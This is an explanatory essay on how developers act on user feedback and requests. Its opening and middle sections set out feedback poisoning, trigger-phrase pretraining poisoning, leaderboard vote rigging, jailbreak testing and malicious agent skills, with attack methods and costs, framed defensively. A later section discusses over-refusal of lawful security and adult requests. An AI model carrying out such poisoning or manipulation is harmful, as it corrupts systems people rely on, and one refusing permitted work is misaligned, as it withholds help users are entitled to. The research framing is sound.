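People can also shape the log on purpose, by giving misleading requests or ratings so that later training changes the model. This is called feedback poisoning, and it doesn't require breaking into the developer's computers. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI systems, points out that attackers could get a chatbot to give bad answers and then give those answers a thumbs-up, shifting its behaviour a little with each update.

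### An attacker with only a rating button

Most research on poisoning assumes an attacker with more power than an ordinary user. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, consider one who controls the training software and can switch which of two answers is marked as preferred. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, study an attacker who is an ordinary user and chooses what to ask and how to rate the reply. Because the model writes every answer, this attacker seems able to encourage only what the model already says.

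The attacker gets round this by wording a request so that the model is about equally likely to give a true statement or a false one, then approving the false one and disapproving the true one. The balance matters. If the false answer has probability *p*, then in simple reinforcement learning each conversation pushes the model towards it, on average, in proportion to

*p*(1 − *p*)

which is 0.25 when *p* is one half and about 0.01 when *p* is 1%. A balanced request therefore moves the model some 25 times as much as waiting for a rare mistake. Such requests are easy to write. In trials, GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, and two models with 7 billion parameters gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

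The same weights produce the model's responses in this odd exercise and its answers to plain questions, so a statement that becomes more likely in the exercise also becomes somewhat more likely elsewhere. More of the change should carry over if the two situations look alike, and Hillel and colleagues did get a larger effect when they added the plain question to the contrived request.

### What the ratings changed

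The researchers invented an animal called a wag. They trained the model Zephyr-7B on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. They then asked it to choose between a description of the wag and a statement that no such animal exists. The model chose the false description 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the poisoned requests had included the plain question. The researchers also tried false financial news, such as a 9% fall in an American share index, and code that skips the check that a website is genuine.

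| What the attacker promoted | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% → 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 34% → 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% after the attack | 60% after the attack |

Guessing between two options would score 50%. The weaker version of the attack therefore stopped the model from rejecting the invented animal, but didn't make it favour the false answer. The model was also poor at the financial questions before the attack.

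People seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared answers, so its free-form answers matter more. In those, the model went back to its usual facts even when 2,000 of 5,000 training examples were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false claim appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was the exception, and Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because it is easier to push a model towards something it can already do than to overturn what it has learned. Many real programs skip that website check, so the attack only had to make the model more likely to write code in a way it had already learned.

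The training method also matters, and those results came from preference tuning on single ratings. When the tuning used pairs of answers instead, the effect on multiple-choice questions was only 11%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also used pairs, with an attacker who could write the answers. Poisoning 10% of the pairs produced the unwanted behaviour 30% of the time in one small model and 7% in another, because the models' learned preference carried over only partly to what they wrote.

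Hillel and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that a model can learn content as well as tone from ratings, and the result for code is worrying. The experiment is much weaker evidence that a stranger could do this to ChatGPT, because the researchers built the feedback log themselves and couldn't test whatever safeguards commercial developers use.

### The number matters more than the share

An attacker can influence a model even when most of the feedback comes from honest users. In the test with financial news, about 100 poisoned examples had a significant effect. When the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues think the ordinary feedback did little to counteract the poisoned examples because it was about other things.

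Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included hidden documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

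A secret phrase or a made-up headline rarely appears in honest data, so little in that data contradicts it. An attacker who wanted a chatbot to call a popular phone unreliable would have to compete with thousands of honest ratings on the same subject. Neither experiment tested this case.

These counts also cover only the ratings that reach the training set. If a developer trains on a random 1% of rated conversations, an attacker needs about 10,000 ratings in the log to get 100 into training. Small systems that train on all their feedback are more exposed. At NVIDIA, 100 extra thumbs-downs from a malicious employee would have made up about a sixth of the in-house assistant's three-month total, though experts there checked the errors before retraining.

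### Propaganda in the pretraining data

An attacker can also reach a model without using it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether comments posted on ordinary web pages could end up in pretraining data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. About 72% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the usual quality filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

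0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them, and they may have underestimated how many bots real sites block.

The researchers then pretrained small models on text in which 0.1% of the material favoured one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the promoted brand in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Both then went through instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, using data that contained no propaganda. Afterwards the poisoned model scored 54.0% and the clean one 51.3%, so the gap had shrunk from 19 points to less than three. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the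 two largest kept under 15%.

In tests by Souly and colleagues, further clean training also slowly weakened the planted behaviour, although they didn't check whether it would survive the full training that a commercial assistant gets. Poisoned feedback enters at a later stage, so less training follows that might remove its effect. If the developer keeps retraining the model, new honest feedback might still gradually remove the effect, unless the attacker keeps submitting poisoned ratings.

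### What Tay did and didn't learn

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter. Within 16 hours it had posted more than 95,000 tweets, many of them abusive, and Microsoft suspended it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), a post on the message board 4chan had urged people to flood Tay with hateful language. Users exploited a function that made Tay repeat whatever they told it to, and Tay also absorbed some of their language and used it unprompted. In the article's example, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism".

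Tay clearly repeated what users wrote. A 2016 news report in the AI Incident Database found that many of its nastiest tweets copied users, though some odd ones came unprompted. But Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all. The blogger Smerity noticed in *TayAndYou* that many of the replies that got the most attention were almost exact copies of old tweets, and concluded that the training data had been toxic before launch. The Gervais reply doesn't settle whether Tay learned from users, since a model trained on offensive tweets could have produced it as soon as it launched.

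Tay is good evidence that organised users can make a chatbot say vile things in public, but poor evidence that they can retrain one, because a chatbot can copy a user's words without any change to its weights. Smerity thought that even a profanity filter would have caught most of the worst cases.

### Votes on public leaderboards

Developers also watch public rankings such as LM Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote without knowing which models wrote the answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a simple program could tell with about 95% accuracy whether a particular model had written an answer, based on which words the answer contained.

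In simulations based on real voting records from Chatbot Arena, raising a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 dishonest votes. The site picks models at random, so an attacker would have to submit about 206,000 prompts to get that many chances to vote for the model. Lower down, where models have fewer votes, climbing four places took only 381. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) improved a model's rank with only hundreds of votes by also rigging comparisons between other models, which changed its rivals' scores. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena knew of no real attempts and already had defences against bots.

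Hiding a model's name does even less to prevent manipulation inside a product. When ChatGPT offers two answers, someone who wants to promote a brand can choose the one that praises it without knowing which model wrote it.

### When users organise openly

Some groups change their data for reasons that many people would support. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) describes research in which members of a minority relabel their own data to get fairer treatment from an algorithm. It traces such work to data leverage, the power users have because a company's systems depend on data that they can withhold, redirect or alter.

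*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) tested this on a large model that suggests songs to continue a playlist. Adding one song to a random sample of its training playlists made the model recommend that song more often, while other listeners' recommendations stayed much the same.

Groups find it harder to coordinate in practice than in theory. *Sync or Sink* (2025) points out that earlier theory assumed perfect coordination, and it works out what happens when members make mistakes or several groups act at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how success depends on the groups' sizes and on how well their goals fit together. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) lets each group calculate limits on its success when it knows only part of what the others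 plan. These papers study systems that sort things into categories, so their findings may not apply to chatbots.

A campaign like this can look just like an attack in a log, so a developer needs some way to separate manipulation from legitimate demand. Honesty is a better test than coordination, because one person can poison a model alone, while the users who wanted GPT-4o back campaigned together in public. Those users really did want the old model, whereas someone who approves of a statement about wags doesn't believe it and has no use for the answer. If a group of Burmese speakers agreed to rate every bad answer they got for a month, each rating would be true, and the developer would learn about people who are undercounted in its log.

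The playlist campaign is harder to judge, because its members would add the song partly to move the algorithm. In its defence, other listeners lose little, and users have few other ways to influence a platform. That defence would be much weaker if a record company had paid the members.

People can rate answers honestly and still be wrong about the facts. Suppose ten thousand people sincerely believe that a safe vaccine is dangerous, and mark down every accurate answer about it. Training a model on those ratings would lead it to give everyone else false medical information. These people are still entitled to ask for a clearer explanation or a less condescending tone, and a developer could reasonably act on those requests.

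Even a legitimate campaign distorts the statistics, because developers usually treat ratings as a sample of what users in general think. A thousand coordinated ratings show only that a thousand people want something. A developer could treat them as a petition, recording the request and the number of people behind it while leaving the ratings out of the reward. A public channel for such requests would also give groups less reason to tamper with training data.

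### Defences and what they cost

The cost of an attack on a leaderboard can be estimated as

accounts needed × price of an account + actions × cost of each action + cost of recognising the model

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that moving a model from fifth place to first would cost about $440 if the site had no defences. Almost all of that would go on a program to recognise the model's answers. If the site ignored prompts that had been used before, the attacker would need a new program for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, which would raise the total to roughly $450,000. This defence wouldn't stop a company promoting its own model, because the company could recognise the model's answers from its own records.

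An attacker who poisons a product's feedback doesn't need to recognise anything, so the developer has to make the attack harder or more expensive in other ways. One way is to limit how many ratings count from each account. If an attacker needs 10,000 ratings in a month and only ten per account count, the attack takes 1,000 accounts. At a dollar each, they would cost $1,000, which would deter a prankster but not a business with something to sell. Tight limits also discard honest feedback. The leaderboard researchers suggest the median user's activity as a possible limit, which would affect nearly half of honest users. Requiring a login makes accounts more expensive, but people may behave differently when they are not anonymous.

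A developer can also give more weight to people it trusts, such as long-standing customers or users whose past ratings experts have confirmed. This gives newcomers less weight. It also gives minorities less weight if the developer measures trust by agreement with other users, and their needs are already underrepresented in the log. The remedy from the keyboard experiment did the opposite and gave more weight to examples where the model did badly, but those may include poisoned examples. Checking a sample of the unusual ratings by hand avoids having to choose between the two approaches, but it requires paid reviewers.

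Discarding contrived contexts would counter the attack that Hillel and colleagues describe. If the user's message supplied the statement that the model repeated, a thumbs-up is almost no evidence of the answer's quality, so the developer can leave the rating out of training. The filter would also remove honest ratings of quizzes, games and fiction, which a developer might keep only for judging style. An attacker could switch to more natural requests, but would then have to wait longer for the model to make the desired mistake.

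Software can look for coordinated ratings. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a travel assistant that learns which airlines people like, and an attacker whose ratings gradually push it towards one airline. A warning sign would be a sudden 400% rise in five-star ratings from a single region. But an update that greatly improved the assistant's Burmese might cause the same rise, so someone should investigate before deleting the ratings.

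The leaderboard researchers propose a test for individual voters. It calculates how likely an honest user would be to make the same series of choices as the voter, and flags voters whose choices are more unusual than those of 99% of simulated honest users. It therefore wrongly flags about 1% of honest voters. If 1,000 of a million voters were attackers, the test would flag about 10,000 honest ones, so even if it caught every attacker, about 91% of the people it flagged would be innocent. Attackers can also evade the test by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the model they favour isn't in the comparison. The site can catch them by publishing slightly altered rankings, but that makes the leaderboard less accurate for everybody.

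Finally, the developer can test each new checkpoint on facts kept out of training. The questions have to cover the subjects in the new feedback, because general tests can miss the change. The score on a broad knowledge test hardly changed while Zephyr-7B was learning about wags. When Entezami and Naseh reversed a quarter of the preferences concerning hate speech, one reward model's accuracy fell only from 65.7% to 63.7%, which a developer could easily mistake for noise. If the latest batch contains an unusual number of approved answers about one company's shares, the developer should ask the old and new checkpoints about those shares and compare their answers. Someone has to supply correct answers and keep them up to date, which is slow for a product that retrains every few hours, and no list of questions will reveal a behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase.

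Developers can avoid much of this work by using feedback to find gaps but not to supply the facts, as Airbnb does when staff flag missing information. An attacker who floods such a system with complaints can waste staff time but can't choose what the model learns to say.

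## Adding abilities because users ask for them

When Airbnb's staff flag a missing policy, a developer only has to add it. Users also ask for things that an assistant refuses to do, has no means of doing or never learned to do. A developer can respond by improving an existing ability, loosening a refusal, connecting a tool or training a new ability. These responses carry very different risks, and the developer can rarely tell from the log which one a request calls for.

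### Four responses to one request

Suppose a small company's administrator asks an assistant to test the company's web server for security holes and gets nothing useful. If the model read the server's code but missed the flaw, training it on more examples would improve an ability it already has. In most subjects this is the least risky response, because a mistake only means another poor answer and the developer can measure progress on known cases. It is riskier in security, because a model that gets better at finding flaws can also find them for attackers.

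Perhaps the model could have found the flaw but refused to look. The developer can loosen the refusal quickly, but the change applies to everyone the model had been turning away, including the people the refusal was meant to stop. Developers will be drawn to this option if their logs count refusals as failures. If they restore the refusal later, people will still have whatever the model has already told them.

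If the model can produce the right commands but can't reach the server, the developer can connect a tool that runs them on the company's network. A mistake might then crash the server for the company's customers. The developer can at least restrict the tool's permissions or disconnect it.

The last possibility is that the model can't turn a software flaw into a working exploit, and the developer would have to train it to. The effects of that training are the hardest to predict, because training on one task often improves performance on related tasks. The developer may also be unable to remove the ability cleanly without going back to an earlier checkpoint. Some abilities appear without anyone asking for them. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that it had never explicitly trained its strongest models to predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, yet they did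 this better than specialised protein models. The ability is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had to decide who could use it, whether or not users had asked for it.

### Why the number of requests cancels out

Suppose a user pastes in the code of a login page and asks the AI to find a flaw and write a program proving that someone could use it to get in. A defender would run the program on a test copy and then fix the flaw, while an attacker would run it on somebody else's website. Both can make identical requests, and both may give the answer a thumbs-up because it worked. The people whose data the attacker steals took no part in the conversation. Asking users to state their purpose doesn't help much, since an attacker can type "I am authorised to test this" as easily as anyone.

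The net benefit of answering such requests is roughly

*N* × [ (1 − *m*) × *b* − *m* × *h* ]

where *N* is the number of requests, *m* the share that come from attackers, *b* the benefit of helping an honest user and *h* the harm that helping an attacker does to other people. Suppose *b* is 1, *h* is 5,000 and one request in a thousand comes from an attacker. Each request then does about 4 units of net harm on average. If demand grows tenfold, so does the total harm. *N* can make the result bigger but can't turn a loss into a gain, which depends entirely on *m*, *b* and *h*. With these numbers, answering is worthwhile only if fewer than about one request in 5,000 comes from an attacker.

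The log contains neither *m* nor *h*. The harm should include only what an attacker couldn't have done with help from elsewhere. Developers call this uplift, and they have to estimate it by experiment because no count of requests could indicate it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one such test of Anthropic's newest model. Of 16 people working on a problem about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These opinions and grades give only a rough idea of uplift.

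### One model with two levels of access

A developer can turn the loss in that example into a gain by changing who gets the answer. If vetting cut the share of attackers to one in 100,000, each request would do about 0.95 units of net good. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) describes such an arrangement. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

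Fable's safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for possible misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, in most applications flagged cybersecurity requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. This still gives honest users some help but limits attackers to what the weaker model can provide.

For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access.

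| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of power grids or interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

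Individuals must show a government photo ID. A testing firm applying for the Red Team tier needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation, and must attest that it runs background checks. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage at every tier. High demand is delaying Red Team reviews but has not made approval easier to get.

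This arrangement sometimes blocks honest users. When the first Fable came out in June, Anthropic said that the safeguards were deliberately cautious and would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. *Claude Fable 5*, from the testing firm CovertSwarm, replied that for people who do security work, "that 5% is the job". Other Claude models also blocked requests. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a developer of security software complained that the editor had become almost unusable with Opus 4.8 and that there seemed to be no way to apply for verification through Cursor. Helton had more success with verification, and reports in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* getting approval for dual-use work a few days after registering.

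These complaints had some effect. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, September 2026) presents the release as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. The release's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, and says that anyone may now use the model to look for flaws in source code. It adds that Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, and that the classifiers would still block some harmless requests. The feedback showed where the safeguards were too broad, but Anthropic's own tests of the model limited how far it would narrow them. For the login-page request, Fable 5.1 would look for the flaw, but Anthropic lists building an exploit among the requests that should go to a weaker model.

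The cybersecurity safeguards can also interfere with unrelated tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (Paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because of this interference. In November the gap on a different but related science benchmark was only 0.7 points (74.6% against 75.3%). Paddo also notes that in Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack happened while the fallback model was answering. Sending a request to a weaker model can therefore expose an honest user to a model that is easier to attack.

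Split access is still the best answer so far to requests like the one about the login page, because it relies on facts about the user that a chat log doesn't contain. But it can fail. Before the June launch, more than 1,000 hours of testing in a public bounty programme found no universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards). However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. An approved firm could also have a dishonest employee, which is presumably why Anthropic asks for background checks and requires data retention to monitor for misuse.

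### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

In October 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, in keeping with a principle to "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned the release for December, then delayed it to the first quarter of 2026. It later delayed the feature again, saying that other improvements had higher priority, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. In late March it put the plan on hold indefinitely. The feature still had no release date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

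The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes several objections to the erotic feature. OpenAI's advisers feared that sexual conversations would lead to unhealthy emotional attachment and harm users' mental health. The company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Some employees couldn't see how the feature served OpenAI's mission, and some investors thought it would bring in too little revenue to justify the damage to the company's reputation.

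The plan also had two technical problems. OpenAI had built its models to avoid sexual content, so getting them to write it reliably took new training, not just loosened refusals. When engineers trained the models on datasets that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out.

The other problem was verifying users' ages. OpenAI planned to have an AI system estimate them, and in internal tests it was wrong about 10% of the time. The Next Web calls this a catastrophe waiting to happen, but the harm depends largely on how many of the errors admit minors and how many block adults, which it doesn't report. Suppose a million people try to use the feature, 50,000 of them are under 18, and the system is wrong about a tenth of each group. It would annoy 95,000 adults by blocking them, and it would admit 5,000 minors. A stricter setting would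 admit fewer minors and block more adults. OpenAI could instead ask everyone for an identity document, as Anthropic does with individual security researchers, but many people would be reluctant to show one before an erotic conversation.

It isn't clear which argument settled the matter. The Next Web suggests it may have been the investors' view of the economics. TechSpot reports that OpenAI said it was refocusing on other products. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company also wants to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides. Those effects are worth studying, but OpenAI announced the feature before it discovered how hard it would be to supply safely, even though the objections about age and attachment were foreseeable in October.

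### Harmless training can weaken refusals

OpenAI's engineers meant to change how their models handled sexual content, but training can also weaken refusals that nobody meant to change, even when every example is harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests and helpful answers, then gave them harmful instructions. A judge model gave the worst possible safety rating to about 5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers before fine-tuning and 32% after. For the smaller Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from under 1% to 16%. Mixing safety examples into the training data reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

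A likely reason is that such datasets contain almost nothing except compliance, so the model learns to comply. Some harmless examples do far more damage than others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson picked the 100 harmless examples that most resembled harmful ones in their effect on the model. After training on those, Llama-2-7b-Chat complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with under 20% after training on a random selection. Many of the damaging examples were lists or maths questions, which are common in any chatbot's log and would pass a filter for offensive content.

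Later work suggests that the loss of safety is partly avoidable. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) blame much of it on poor training settings. By choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps more carefully, they cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% without reducing usefulness or adding safety data. They counted unsafe responses by matching keywords, which is a crude measure.

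All three experiments used models that are now old, and most were small, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. But the effect has also appeared outside the laboratory. Meta's chatbot committed slightly more safety violations after training on heart reactions, despite a separate reward for safety. A developer that trains a model on spreadsheet questions should therefore test afterwards whether it still refuses harmful requests, such as help forging a prescription.

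### Agents that write or download skills

Some agents add abilities to themselves without any training. When an agent fails at a task, it can write a skill, which is a file of instructions, sometimes with program code, that it reads when a similar task comes up. For example, Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, wrote a short program for a task such as making a tool, ran it in the game, read the error messages and tried again. Voyager saved the program to a library for later use only after a second call to the language model confirmed that the task was complete. Without that check, the agent discovered 73% fewer kinds of item.

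More recent evidence is less favourable to self-written skills. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents on 86 tasks in fields from software to healthcare. Carefully prepared skills raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points, but lowered it on some tasks. Skills that the models wrote for themselves brought no benefit on average. The models wrote these before attempting the task and so had no failures to learn from, which means the result doesn't rule out gains from a loop like Voyager's. It suggests that a model that can't do a job often can't write good instructions for it. Minecraft also shows immediately whether a program worked, whereas an agent that writes a skill for cancelling flights may get no such feedback and save a method that doesn't cancel them.

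An agent or its user can also download a skill that someone else wrote. In February 2026 the security company Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills it found on ClawHub, a public marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and reported in *ClawHavoc* that 341 were malicious. It traced 335 of them to a single campaign. Those 335 posed as things people wanted, such as cryptocurrency trackers and YouTube tools, and came with professional-looking instructions to install a required program first. On Apple computers that program was malware that steals passwords and other private data.

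Attackers can study demand as well as developers can, and they can publish a malicious skill for a popular request that no trustworthy skill satisfies. An agent that fetches a skill whenever it fails looks for help where its own knowledge is weakest, so it is poorly equipped to judge what it finds. It also skips most of the steps at which a developer might notice a problem, such as ranking requests, preparing training data and testing a new checkpoint. A self-written skill needs inspection before use if it can read passwords or send money, but not if it only reformats a table and the agent has no access to anything else.

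### When refusing does more harm

Every refusal does some harm, and developers can easily underestimate it because the users affected often leave. A security team that can't test its own server may leave a vulnerability for someone else to find. An adult who wants to read or write erotica is asking for something lawful in most countries. Demand also persists after a refusal. The Next Web notes that smaller companies under less scrutiny already sell AI-generated adult content, and TechSpot contrasts ChatGPT with its competitor Grok, which has a "Spicy mode" and looser restrictions.

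Whether this justifies saying yes depends on how many people switch and what they switch to. Counting only harm, refusing is the safer choice if

share of refused users who switch × (harm per user elsewhere ÷ harm per user here) < 1

Suppose a developer refuses to add an ability, and some of the users who wanted it move to a supplier that does twice as much harm. If 80% of them move, the total harm is 1.6 times what it would have been had the developer added the ability, so the refusal has made things worse. If 30% move, it is 0.6 times, and the refusal has helped. Developers seldom know what share of users will move. Kireyev found that refusals often make people less likely to continue a conversation, but did not find out where they went next. A developer could ask a sample of these users.

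The argument is strong for erotica, because users can find close substitutes, and some of the companies offering them are probably less careful than OpenAI would be about users' ages and emotional attachment. But it doesn't excuse a release that lets in thousands of minors, many of whom might never have looked for such a service outside an app they already use for homework.

The argument is much weaker for writing exploits, as long as the developer's model is well ahead of the others. Attackers who switch to a worse model can do less damage, so refusing helps no matter how many switch. That advantage lasts only until a rival releases an equally good model with fewer safeguards. Refusing then mainly holds back defenders, so a developer in Anthropic's position has good reason to clear its backlog of Red Team applications before that release.

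## Laws that approve a system's changes in advance

Anthropic and OpenAI made their own decisions about who may use Mythos and whether to shelve adult mode, respectively. A company that sells software for reading lung scans has less freedom, because a regulator has to authorise the product first. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that US regulators evaluate a medical device at one point in time and expect it to stay much the same afterwards. Software that retrains on new data keeps changing, and requiring a new application for every retraining would make frequent updates impractical. The United States and the European Union therefore both let developers get a range of changes accepted at the start.

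### The American change plan

In the United States, a device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives detailed advice. FDA issued the current version in August 2025, keeping the same three parts.

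The first part describes each planned change. The 2024 text recommends a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also has to state how often updates will come, whether all copies of the device will get the same updates, and whether people or software will carry them out.

The second part, the method, covers where new training data will come from, what triggers retraining, which tests a new version must pass, and how users will hear about it. If a version fails its tests because of the planned change, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out.

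The third part is the impact assessment, which sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will reduce the risks.

The method also guards against gradual drift, because the maker compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version.

Under an authorised plan, a maker can retrain on new data of the same kind, support new equipment such as another model of X-ray machine, or improve results for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves, but it can't give the device a new purpose. A significant change that isn't in the plan, or that departs from the agreed method, probably needs a new submission, and the FDA can seize a device whose maker ignores the plan.

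The advice covers updates that software makes without human review. The FDA will consider them case by case and suggests that makers limit how far they can go. In practice, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), devices on the market are generally locked, and even a change within a plan goes through controlled testing first.

### An alarm that learned to predict

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects real emergencies about as well as the original. In the first scenario, the retrained model does both, so the maker updates the labelling, informs users and releases the new version without another submission.

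In the second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, which the old one couldn't do. The maker wants to advertise this ability and needs a new submission to do so, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Both scenarios begin with ordinary retraining, and nobody set out to add the new ability.

In another example, software helps doctors assess skin lesions. Its maker may extend it to more smartphones if their cameras meet the plan's specification, but a version for patients needs a new submission. Patients could misread the result without a doctor, and that risk stays the same even if many of them want the software.

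Fibresolve, a device authorised in 2024, reads chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of the device's maker, describes an update made under the device's plan. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, but returns to the first version's method when the lung measurement is missing.

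The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version found 37 of the 83 people with the disease, compared with 34 for the old one, and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. The differences could easily be due to chance, but the update only had to meet the original device's targets and show that it wasn't ten percentage points worse than the old version. How strict an approved plan is depends on the thresholds it sets, and this margin is generous. The old version found 41% of cases, so a ten-point loss would mean finding about a quarter fewer.

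Few makers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found the highest share, with 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024, or one in six. The consultancy Innolitics found 30 among 295 devices from 2025. The last two counts total 58 plans in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three, so the researchers must have counted differently or missed some.

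It isn't clear why so few AI-enabled devices use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Dabek and colleagues, who refer to "unidentified barriers". One barrier may be that the plans are hard to write. In RAPS's *FDA official discusses use cases, limits*, an FDA official reports that companies struggle to decide how much detail to give about the changes they want to make.

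### Systems that keep learning under EU law

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for high-risk systems, which include software that helps decide who gets a job or a school place, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A developer must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before selling it.

Article 15(4) covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. The developer must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. For example, a program that ranks job applicants might learn from which ones recruiters interview. If it ranks women slightly too low, recruiters will interview fewer women, and the next round of training will have less evidence that women are good candidates. The developer might break the loop by also showing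 recruiters some applicants picked at random. The Act doesn't prescribe a method or set a numerical limit on the bias.

Other changes require a new conformity assessment if they amount to a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the developer didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the developer fixed them in advance at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

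The developer of the ranking program could therefore document a plan to retrain it every three months on new applications, with a limit on how far its accuracy may differ between men and women. Retraining within that limit wouldn't need a new assessment, but adapting the program to recommend which employees to dismiss would need one unless the first assessment had covered that purpose.

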